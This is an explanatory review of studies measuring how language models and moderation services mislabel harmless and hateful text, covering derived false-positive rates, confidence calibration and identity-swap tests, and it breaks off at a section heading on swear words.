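Zhang and colleagues measured false flags and confidence on the same messages. They presented the study at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. It used three models that are now long out of date: LLaMA-2-7b, a small open chat model from Meta; Mixtral-8x7b, a larger open model from the French company Mistral; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the study is still worth examining closely because its explanation for the false flags is widely shared and its calibration results are easy to misread.

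### The design

Earlier researchers had found that chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to "kill" a Python process, apparently because of a single word. Zhang's team wanted to know whether models also overreact when a text contains no such word. They took messages from Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, discarded any with profanity, and sampled equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. This left 1,200 messages each from Latent Hatred and SBIC, and 260 from ToxiGen.

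They asked for a label in five ways:

- a plain question with the answer "Yes" or "No"
- a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No"
- a cloze test, in which the model fills a blank with "hateful" or "neutral"
- a yes-or-no answer followed by a step-by-step explanation
- a yes-or-no answer followed by the name of the person or group under attack

The paper calls the fourth form chain-of-thought, a term that normally means a model reasons before it answers. Here the model gave its label before its explanation, so the explanation could not affect the label.

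Each prompt also contained six worked examples, half of them hateful. The team adjusted each model's settings to improve its results. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 always gave their most probable answer, but Mixtral sampled its answers with some randomness, so they could have changed on a second run.

### Working out the false-positive rate

The paper reports precision, recall and F1, but no false-positive rate. On a balanced test set, it follows from the first two. Suppose there are $N$ hostile and $N$ harmless messages. A model with recall $r$ flags $rN$ hostile ones. If its precision is $p$, it flags $rN/p$ messages in total, and the rest of those are false flags:

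$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{rN/p - rN}{N} = r\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

With the cloze prompt on Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2 had a recall of 0.926 and a precision of 0.595. It therefore flagged about 555 of the 600 hateful tweets and 933 tweets altogether. The other 378 were harmless, which is 63% of the harmless tweets. (On an unbalanced set, the result must also be multiplied by the ratio of hostile to harmless messages.)

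The last column below shows the rates the formula gives for all 15 combinations of model and prompt on Latent Hatred. The rates are approximate because some recall figures imply that a few answers went uncounted.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | Plain question | 64% | 80% | 0.71 | 46% |
| | Choice | 61% | 69% | 0.65 | 43% |
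| | Cloze | 60% | 93% | 0.72 | 63% |
| | Explanation | 65% | 61% | 0.63 | 33% |
| | Target | 60% | 84% | 0.70 | 56% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | Plain question | 58% | 83% | 0.68 | 61% |
| | Choice | 52% | 99.5% | 0.68 | 93% |
| | Cloze | 50% | 99.8% | 0.67 | 99% |
| | Explanation | 62% | 81% | 0.70 | 51% |
| | Target | 61% | 81% | 0.69 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plain question | 76% | 63% | 0.69 | 20% |
| | Choice | 70% | 76% | 0.73 | 32% |
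| | Cloze | 74% | 69% | 0.72 | 25% |
| | Explanation | 73% | 72% | 0.73 | 26% |
| | Target | 75% | 66% | 0.70 | 22% |
| A rule that flags everything | | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |

The F1 of 0.71 in the first row is a correction. The paper prints 0.64, which doesn't fit its own precision and recall.

F1 hides most of the variation in the last column. All 15 scores lie between 0.63 and 0.73, while the false-positive rates run from 20% to 99%. With the cloze prompt, LLaMA-2 even has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-3.5, although it made about 422 errors on the 1,200 tweets and GPT-3.5 made about 332. The reason is visible when F1 is written in terms of counts:

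$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hostile flagged}}{2 \times \text{hostile flagged} + \text{harmless flagged} + \text{hostile missed}}$$

F1 gives a model no direct credit for leaving harmless messages unflagged. GPT-3.5 scored 0.69 when asked a plain question, barely above the 0.67 that a rule flagging every tweet would score, even though it left 80% of the harmless tweets unflagged and the rule would leave none. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on F1 alone.

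The study tested for oversensitivity by checking whether a model's recall exceeded its precision. This happens exactly when a model flags more messages than are really hostile, so the test shows which way the errors lean but not how many there are. The study describes LLaMA-2 with the explanation prompt as relatively balanced, but the model wrongly flagged a third of the harmless tweets and missed 39% of the hateful ones. The study also concludes that GPT-3.5 was not excessively sensitive. That is fair as a statement about balance, but a tool that flags between a fifth and a third of harmless tweets would still be hard to use.

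The rates were lower on SBIC and much lower on ToxiGen. Each cell gives the range over the five prompts:

| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 33–63% | 18–41% | 5–18% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 51–99% | 21–100% | 0–22% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20–32% | 7–13% | 0% |

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar figure for SBIC. GPT-4o wrongly labelled as toxic about 7% of the 23,457 harmless SBIC comments that contained no offensive terms.

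With the choice prompt, Mixtral flagged every SBIC post, hateful or harmless, and nearly every tweet from Latent Hatred. A model that gives the same answer to 1,200 different posts isn't responding to their content. Something about the answer format or the worked examples probably caused this, so the 93% shouldn't count as evidence of sensitivity to particular groups. On ToxiGen, Mixtral flagged none of the harmless sentences and only 16% of the hateful ones, so the low end of its range there isn't a sign of good detection either.

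### Did group names cause the false flags?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the oversensitivity to "sensitive groups and topics" in harmless text. Their main example is a news headline from the harmless half of the data, "vandals target black women Maryland home". The headline reports a crime against members of a group but expresses no hostility to them. They argue that the models did better on ToxiGen because its harmless sentences lack this kind of content. Their examples from ToxiGen include a sentence about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century and another about the relief of confiding in someone.

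The Muslim example shows that a group's name wasn't enough to cause a false flag. ToxiGen as a whole supports this, since Hartvigsen and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to mention minority groups in harmless sentences as well as toxic ones. If the name alone caused false flags, the models should have flagged many of the harmless sentences. The cause must therefore be the topic, or the combination of group and topic.

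Two independent studies offer some evidence for this. ElSherief and colleagues examined the false positives of a BERT classifier they had trained on Latent Hatred and found it oversensitive to "Jew" and "Black", and also to war, race and any discussion of diversity. Wang's team tested the effect of topic by putting a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless news comments, saying either that someone was discussing "something" or that a politician was discussing politics. The political introduction raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.9% for GPT-3.5, from 0.6% to 0.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 5.6% to 6.2% for the small open model Llama-3.1 8B. The largest increase for any introduction was 1.2 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 when the speaker was described as a Republican.

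So a topic can cause false flags, but these effects are much smaller than the gap of 20 percentage points or more between Latent Hatred and ToxiGen. An introduction changes the topic only weakly, because the comment itself stays the same, and Wang and colleagues counted only comments that a model rated at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. A stronger change of topic might have a larger effect.

The bigger problem is that Zhang's team compared whole datasets, which differ in much more than groups and topics.

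The datasets differ in wording. The Latent Hatred tweets are mostly terse messages from hate groups and their followers. GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's sentences, imitating blogs and news articles for the harmless ones and posts from hate forums and Reddit for the toxic ones. A model might separate the two by style without understanding either. ElSherief and colleagues report that 31% of SBIC's posts are questions leading up to a mean joke, so a model could flag a harmless riddle because it has the same form.

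Some of the labels are also doubtful. For Latent Hatred, crowd workers first marked 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. Trained annotators then rejected 756 of those, or 15%, as not hateful. Nobody rechecked the 13,291 tweets marked harmless, so some of the supposed false positives may be hateful tweets that the crowd workers missed.

If 15% of the "harmless" tweets were really hateful, and each model flagged them as often as it flagged the other hateful tweets, correcting the labels would lower both models' false-positive rates. By a rough calculation, LLaMA-2's rate with the cloze prompt would fall from 63% to 58%, and GPT-3.5's with the plain question from 20% to 12%. Labeling errors of this size would explain little of LLaMA-2's false-positive rate and a good part of GPT-3.5's, but the real share of wrong labels is unknown.

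Labels can also wrongly mark harmless posts as hateful. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* cites a tweet reporting that more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin, which the dataset marks as hateful stereotyping, though the tweet looks like a link to a news story. A model that classifies the tweet as not hateful loses recall, even though that may be the correct answer.

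The same study suggests that Latent Hatred is difficult for reasons that have little to do with any one model. When the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tweets directly, its average recall over hateful and harmless tweets was 70%, compared with 71% for GPT-3.5 with the plain question. This isn't a clean comparison, because Gemini had no worked examples and the test sets weren't identical. But missing context and doubtful labels would hold back both models, and Zhang and colleagues also mention differences in difficulty in their appendix.

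To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change one part of a message at a time. The headline could become "vandals target retired couple Maryland home", which keeps the crime and removes the group, or "volunteers repaint black women Maryland home", which keeps the group and removes the crime. Zhang's team didn't do this, though *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) makes similar identity swaps with newer models.

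### The confidence results

Zhang's team tested all three sources of confidence: stated percentages, agreement between runs and token probabilities. Each cell below gives the results for Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, in that order. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other two measures. (When the paper refers to a method achieving the "highest" ECE, it means the best, which is the lowest number.)

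| Model | Confidence from | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | Stated percentage | 0.565 / 0.586 / 0.769 | 0.081 / 0.057 / 0.181 | 0.233 / 0.181 / 0.089 |
| | Agreement | 0.589 / 0.660 / 0.727 | 0.174 / 0.103 / 0.029 | 0.276 / 0.180 / 0.053 |
| | Token probability | 0.637 / 0.749 / 0.889 | 0.154 / 0.094 / 0.041 | 0.244 / 0.165 / 0.047 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Stated percentage | 0.580 / 0.627 / 0.788 | 0.054 / 0.085 / 0.144 | 0.213 / 0.151 / 0.088 |
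| | Agreement | 0.575 / 0.671 / 0.704 | 0.170 / 0.070 / 0.035 | 0.237 / 0.128 / 0.022 |
| | Token probability | 0.667 / 0.858 / 0.959 | 0.151 / 0.067 / 0.045 | 0.219 / 0.118 / 0.021 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | Stated percentage | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.495 | 0.080 / 0.162 / 0.162 | 0.260 / 0.249 / 0.254 |
| | Agreement | 0.532 / 0.716 / 0.732 | 0.213 / 0.112 / 0.093 | 0.316 / 0.214 / 0.069 |
| | Token probability | 0.645 / 0.762 / 0.909 | 0.048 / 0.066 / 0.220 | 0.222 / 0.173 / 0.106 |

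Token probabilities had the highest AUROC for every model on every dataset. Even so, the best result on Latent Hatred was 0.667, so a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. (For Mixtral, an appendix gives 0.710 for what seems to be the same measurement as the 0.645 in the main table.)

On Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2's agreement score and two of Mixtral's three methods did worse than a Brier score of 0.25, which a model would get on any dataset by always reporting 50% confidence. Mixtral's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on any of the three datasets.

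The paper concludes that none of the methods can estimate confidence effectively. That seems too harsh for GPT-3.5's token probabilities, which reached an AUROC of 0.858 on SBIC. Their AUROC of 0.959 on ToxiGen is less reliable, because GPT-3.5 made only four to ten errors there with any single prompt, too few for a precise estimate.

### Why clustered confidence can look calibrated

The most useful finding is that each method's confidence stayed in about the same narrow range whether the dataset was hard or easy. LLaMA-2's stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%, while its agreement scores and token probabilities were mostly above 90%. Mixtral's token probabilities were mostly between 50% and 70%.

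When nearly all the confidence scores sit close to one value, ECE is roughly the distance between that value and the model's overall accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} \approx |\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}|$$

A method then looks well calibrated on any dataset where accuracy happens to fall within the method's usual confidence range. On SBIC, Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 was right 77% of the time, so its stated confidence of 70–80% produced an ECE of just 0.057. On ToxiGen, accuracy rose to 92% but stated confidence barely changed, and ECE tripled to 0.181. The agreement scores, which were above 90%, were overconfident on SBIC, with an ECE of 0.103, but about right on ToxiGen, with an ECE of 0.029.

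Mixtral's token probabilities show the same effect. On Latent Hatred, they had the lowest ECE of any method, 0.048, because the model was right 61% of the time and its confidence was usually near 61%. On ToxiGen, the model was far more accurate, but its token probabilities had the highest ECE in the table, 0.220.

A low ECE on one dataset is therefore a poor reason to choose a method for another. The method with the lowest ECE may not even be the best one on the same dataset. On Latent Hatred, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a much lower ECE than its token probabilities (0.054 against 0.151), but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.580 against 0.667).

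The paper attributes the lower AUROC of stated confidence to excessive caution. Caution alone can't explain it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting 20 points from all of them would leave it unchanged. Ties are a more likely cause, since people and models usually state confidence in round numbers, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. The paper gives a similar explanation for agreement scores, which can take only a few values. Increasing the number of runs from 3 to 13 raised their AUROC, but it levelled off below that of token probabilities.

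Changing the temperature can also shift where a model's confidence scores cluster. Raising it from 0.6 to 1, which evens out a model's token probabilities, lowered LLaMA-2's ECE on Latent Hatred from 0.260 to 0.236 but raised Mixtral's from 0.024 to 0.059. LLaMA-2 had been overconfident, so lowering its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. Mixtral's confidence was already about right, and the higher temperature pushed it too low.

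### Two cautions about the numbers

The worked examples may have created the cluster in stated confidence. The percentages in them average 73%, and LLaMA-2's answers mostly fell between 70% and 80%. On ToxiGen, its accuracy of 92% and ECE of 0.181 imply an average stated confidence of about 74%, provided that it was underconfident throughout, so it may have been copying the examples. GPT-3.5's results on ToxiGen imply an average of 80% or more, so the examples can't have completely determined its answers. Repeating the test with different percentages in the examples would have shown how much they affected the answers. Without that test, the results are weak evidence of the confidence these models would state without the examples' influence.

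Zhang and colleagues also describe ECE as using the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, but their numbers fit the standard formula, which uses the absolute gap, much better. If LLaMA-2's 0.181 on ToxiGen were a squared gap, its confidence and accuracy would typically differ by about 43 percentage points. With 92% accuracy, its stated confidence would have to be around 49%, far below the range the paper reports. The error therefore seems to be in the wording, and readers can treat the published figures as ordinary ECEs.

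## How can a test show that the group's name causes the error?

A model can make more errors on sentences about one group than another without treating the groups differently. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences that quote an insult and 2% of other harmless sentences, whichever group they mention. A benchmark has 100 harmless sentences about Christians and 100 about Muslims, and 10 of the first set and 50 of the second quote an insult. The model will flag about 4% of the sentences about Christians and 11% of those about Muslims. Its false-positive rate is almost three times as high for Muslims, even though swapping the names would change none of its labels.

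The make-up of this benchmark is a confound, a second difference between the groups that could produce the result on its own. Real benchmarks have the same problem. When Becker and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's labels against human ones, the two disagreed on 29% of texts by the older model OPT and 6% of those by GPT-3.5. A group with an unusually large share of OPT's texts would therefore show a higher error rate. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about their own audit of five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. If one group had many more borderline cases, both of its error rates would go up.

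### Ranking a group's comments against everyone else's

Dixon and colleagues' simulation showed that testing each group separately can miss a bias. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background. Their three main measures are all AUROCs for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones:

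- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. A low value means that the model can't separate the toxic ones from the harmless ones.
- BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value points to missed hate.

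Take eight invented comments with these toxicity scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Both toxic comments about the group score higher than both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP is also 1. But one of the group's harmless comments, at 0.7, scores higher than a toxic background comment at 0.6. That puts one of four pairs in the wrong order, so BPSN is 0.75. No threshold would catch all the toxic comments without flagging that harmless one. If the toxic comment at 0.90 had scored 0.15 instead, BNSP would fall to 0.75 and subgroup AUC to 0.5.

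Borkan's team applied the measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using 77,000 template sentences like those in Dixon's experiment. In the first version, subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98 but BPSN was 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than toxic sentences without it. In the sixth version, for which Jigsaw had added harmless training text, BPSN rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". Every term appeared in the same kinds of simple sentence, so differences in wording probably don't explain these gaps.

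The team also tested 1.8 million real comments, and crowd raters marked which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. The real comments revealed more bias than the templates, and the newer version did little better than the old one once longer comments were included. But using real comments brings back the confound. BPSN samples toxic and harmless comments separately, so it doesn't depend on how many comments about a group are toxic, but it does depend on what the harmless ones are like. If harmless comments about gay people come from angrier arguments than other harmless comments, BPSN will be low even for a model that ignores the word "gay". On real comments, these measures show whether a model tends towards false flags or misses for a group, but they don't show why it does.

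### Testing one function at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, which has a separate set of test cases for each of 29 functions that a detector should perform. They chose the functions after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen functions cover hateful text, such as direct threats, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

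The team made most of the cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the template that had produced the case. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

Pairs such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants" keep the group's name and change the meaning, whereas an identity swap keeps the rest of the sentence and changes the name. A detector that flags both sentences in the pair isn't making proper use of the verb. Röttger's team ran the suite on two BERT classifiers, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets, and on two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. These are some of their results, as the percentage of cases that each detector labelled correctly:

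| Type of case | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Positive statements that name a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate in order to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
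| Harmless swearing with no group | 99.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |

BERT 1 flagged 79% of the neutral statements about a group but only 1% of the harmless swearing. This suggests that the name has an effect, though the two kinds of sentence also differ in other ways. SiftNinja's perfect scores mean little, because it labelled almost everything harmless, including 91% of the hate. Röttger and colleagues warn against overinterpreting good results, because passing a test only shows that a model lacks the particular weakness being tested.

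Comparing the groups within the shared templates gives better evidence about the effect of the name. BERT 1 was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on 69–74% of those about each of the other groups. The sentences were otherwise the same, so the change of name must have caused the difference. BERT 2 was least accurate on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%, and Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

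The full HateCheck suite isn't matched in this way. Its 81 cases of reclaimed slurs use just five slurs, which apply to only some of the seven groups. Comparing false-positive rates by group across it therefore reintroduces the confound.

Template results can also depend on how the templates are worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from the test Jigsaw uses for Perspective and wrote 43 variants with much the same meaning, such as "can be described as a" in place of "is a". They ran a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on both sets and added up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. With the new wording, the total gap in false-positive rates fell by 25% and the total gap in false-negative rates rose by 127%. A test with only a few templates may therefore detect a real effect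 but give a badly wrong estimate of its size.

### Running generated sentences through several systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used far more combinations. Each hateful sentence joins "all" or "some" to one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a drain on the system", and may end with one of 70 incitements to hostility or violence. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. (That number fits 54 phrases rather than 55, since 2 × 54 × 71 = 7,668, counting no ending as the 71st option.) They added 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones, and tested seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

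Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of scores across systems was above 0.2.

Some of the difference between these numbers comes from the systems' different scales rather than from disagreement. Perspective scores toxicity, while the researchers asked the general models to rate hate speech from 1 to 10. Even the two moderation services use different thresholds. Mistral's appears to flag text above 0.629 and OpenAI's above 0.40. Comparing one system's scores for different groups avoids this problem.

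On positive sentences without slurs, most of the systems had average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Google's Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan (KKK), whereas OpenAI's gave 0.02 to 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the Mistral and Google systems treat the group's identity as a main signal of hate. The test's design supports this conclusion because the praise was the same for every group.

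Those high scores are not necessarily all mistakes. "All KKK members are great people" praises a hate group, which ElSherief and colleagues would class as implicit hate. Saying that people should "go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants but makes little sense about veterans. Swapping the group's name can therefore change the correct label, and then a model should respond differently. Comparing the scores with human judgments of the same sentences would help separate errors from reasonable distinctions, and the Annenberg School for Communication reports that Fasching and Lelkes are making that comparison.

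*Lost in Moderation* reduces this problem by swapping only neutral terms. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 word pairs, each with a term for a marginalised group and one for the corresponding dominant group. They used these to build 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Most of the marginalised groups' terms raised hostility scores, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, while terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Swapping terms changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, which already had high scores and less room to rise. The effects also varied more in real posts, where the rest of the sentence can interact with the term.

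In another case from the audit, error rates alone would probably have led readers to blame a group's name, but swaps did not support that explanation. Google's moderation service had extremely high false-positive rates for some groups. For example, it flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Based on the service's error rates, the researchers also expected the word "Muslim" to raise its scores a lot, but swapping the word in had no such effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the flags instead.

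### The 2026 identity-swap study

*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, published in November 2026, uses HateCheck's templates to make a strict comparison between groups. The researchers found 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026 they ran the full suite on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They prompted each model for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief reason, without defining hate speech.

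Their main measure is a group's excess error. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ when it names group $g$, and 0 if the label is right. The excess error for group $g$ over a set of templates $T$ is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Bigl(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Bigr)$$

For each template, the formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for the group in question. For example, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand [group] like you" harmless when the group was women and hateful for the other six groups. This template contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the excess for women, and 0 − 1/6 ≈ −0.17 to the excess for each other group. If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, every contribution would be 1 − 6/6 = 0. A template that is hard for every group therefore adds nothing to any group's excess, which removes the confound.

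The researchers calculate excess error separately for hateful and harmless templates. The table shows the results for missed hate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on hateful cases and accuracy on harmless cases across the whole suite.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
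| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

The published figures imply that Hy4 missed about 48 of the 2,275 hateful sentences in the shared templates. Thirty of those were about women, 15 were about immigrants, and about three were about the other five groups combined. An overall accuracy figure would almost completely hide this difference. Here, a group's name makes a model less likely to detect hate, rather than more. The study calls the weakness "structural" because a BERT classifier had it in 2020, but MiniMax shows little sign of it, and Perspective also showed little in the original tests.

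GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 cases about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs, which have no counterpart for some of the other groups. On the shared templates, GLM's excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

Comparing 10.4 with 3.6 overstates the drop, because the first is a rate and the second is a gap between rates. The raw gap between Black people and the other groups was at least 6.8 points, so matching the sentences removed about half of it, or somewhat more. The remaining gap is about three and a half sentences out of 96, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8 points. The researchers say that false-positive disparities "largely vanish" in the controlled comparison, which is a fair summary of the overall pattern but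 a little strong for this case.

### The models' reasons, and a definition that didn't help

The researchers also compared the reasons a model gave for different versions of the same sentence. When Hy4 missed the hate in "I have so much disdain for these women", it described the sentence as strong personal dislike. It described the version about trans people as disdain for a group with a protected characteristic. The researchers used automatic text patterns to find templates with this contrast. A template counted if the model's reason for the missed version denied that the sentence attacked a group or called it personal, and its reason for at least one correctly labelled version mentioned protected status. This was true of 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

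Hy4's reasons are weaker evidence than its labels, and they don't establish what caused the error. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the reason may be a justification after the fact. A model that has just labelled a sentence harmless will also tend to deny that the sentence attacks a group, whichever group that is. Hy4 denied an attack in 60% of the templates where it missed hate against immigrants, not far below the 73% for women.

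In some of the examples, the swap may also change the meaning. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against one person, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws more attention to the group. HateCheck counts abuse of an individual as hate speech only if it targets them for belonging to a protected group, so a reader could defend different labels for the two sentences. However, HateCheck's annotators accepted both as hateful, and Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't have this ambiguity.

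To test whether the errors arose because the models were using a different definition of hate speech, the researchers added HateCheck's definition to the prompt and reran all 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, although the intervals allow a reduction of up to about four points.

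The definition worsened Hy4's handling of sentences about immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave this omission as the reason for passing sentences it had previously flagged. So the model used the definition, and a carelessly drafted list of protected groups can create new errors.

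### Errors that had nothing to do with the name

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to denounce it. It got the other 84% right, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020. Its stated reasons for the wrong flags often mentioned that the words were quoted but still cited them as the problem. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so the group's name didn't cause them.

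All four models also made the same mistake on 26 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Twenty-four of these cases were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels that message harmless because it tests only for hate speech. The models seem to use a broader definition, and many platforms would want to remove such a message.

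### Confidence in the identity-swap study

The confidence scores were a useful guide to errors for some models. AUROC was 0.925 for GLM and 0.904 for DeepSeek, so a right answer usually received more confidence than a wrong one. For MiniMax it was 0.778, and 84% of its errors came with confidence of 0.9 or higher. If a platform sent only MiniMax's labels below 0.9 to human reviewers, they would see 16% of its mistakes.

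The AUROCs for GLM and DeepSeek are far above the 0.50–0.58 that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 for stated confidence on Latent Hatred. Newer models may be better at this, but the difference could also arise because HateCheck's sentences are much clearer than real tweets. The 2024 models also did better on their easiest dataset. The study describes MiniMax's confidence as poorly calibrated but reports no ECE or Brier scores to confirm this.

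The average confidence of the errors also didn't differ systematically between groups. A confidence-based review threshold therefore wouldn't remove the gap in missed hate against women.

### Why simple sentences can hide an effect

The evidence on missed hate is stronger than the evidence on false flags, partly because the study has 325 hateful templates and only 96 harmless ones. DeepSeek's labels for harmless templates never depended on which of the seven groups they named, and the study accordingly gives an excess of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. That interval is too narrow. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same 96 templates, which can't produce an error that isn't already among them. If a model's label depended on the name in a proportion $p$ of harmless sentences, the chance of seeing no such case in 96 independent ones would be

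$$(1-p)^{96}$$

This is still 5% when $p$ is about 3.1%. A real effect of that size could therefore go unnoticed, and it would matter on a platform where more than 99% of messages are harmless.

HateCheck has also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on its sentences and labels, which could have inflated their accuracy. This probably didn't create the gap for women, since the training data would have included the same templates for every group, but it could have hidden other effects. The study also doesn't show how models from American companies would perform.

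The harmless templates are also much simpler than real posts. Most are neutral statements, praise, negated hate or criticism of hate. Some contain grim words, as in "No Muslim deserves to die", but these sentences openly defend the group. None resembles the vandalism headline from Zhang and colleagues' study, which links a group to a crime without openly defending anyone.

A name can have the same influence in both kinds of sentence and change the label in only one. Recall the invented identity term that multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 6, and suppose that a model flags anything above 50%:

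| Sentence | Score without the term | Score with the term | Flagged with the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain statement about a group of friends | 1% | 6% | No |
| A news report of an attack | 20% | 60% | Yes |

A swap test that used only plain statements and recorded only labels would find no effect, even if the group's name raised the detector's scores. There is evidence that this happens with real detectors. In the sixth version of Perspective's model, Borkan and colleagues found a BPSN of 0.99 for "bisexual", so harmless sentences with the word almost never scored higher than toxic ones. But they scored higher than harmless sentences without the word about 91% of the time. The word raised scores, but not enough to cause errors in such simple sentences.

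Excess error also misses any effect that all seven groups share, because it compares them only with each other. If naming any of them made a model equally likely to flag a report of a crime, all seven would have an excess of zero. To detect a shared effect, a researcher would need a version of each sentence that names no protected group.

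## Which harmless uses of hostile words do models flag?

A slur or swear word is stronger evidence of hostility than the name of a group, because messages that contain one are probably hostile more often. But people also swear about late trains, call themselves by words that others once used against them, and repeat an insult to object to it. A model that relies mainly on the word will flag all of these uses.

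### Swear words

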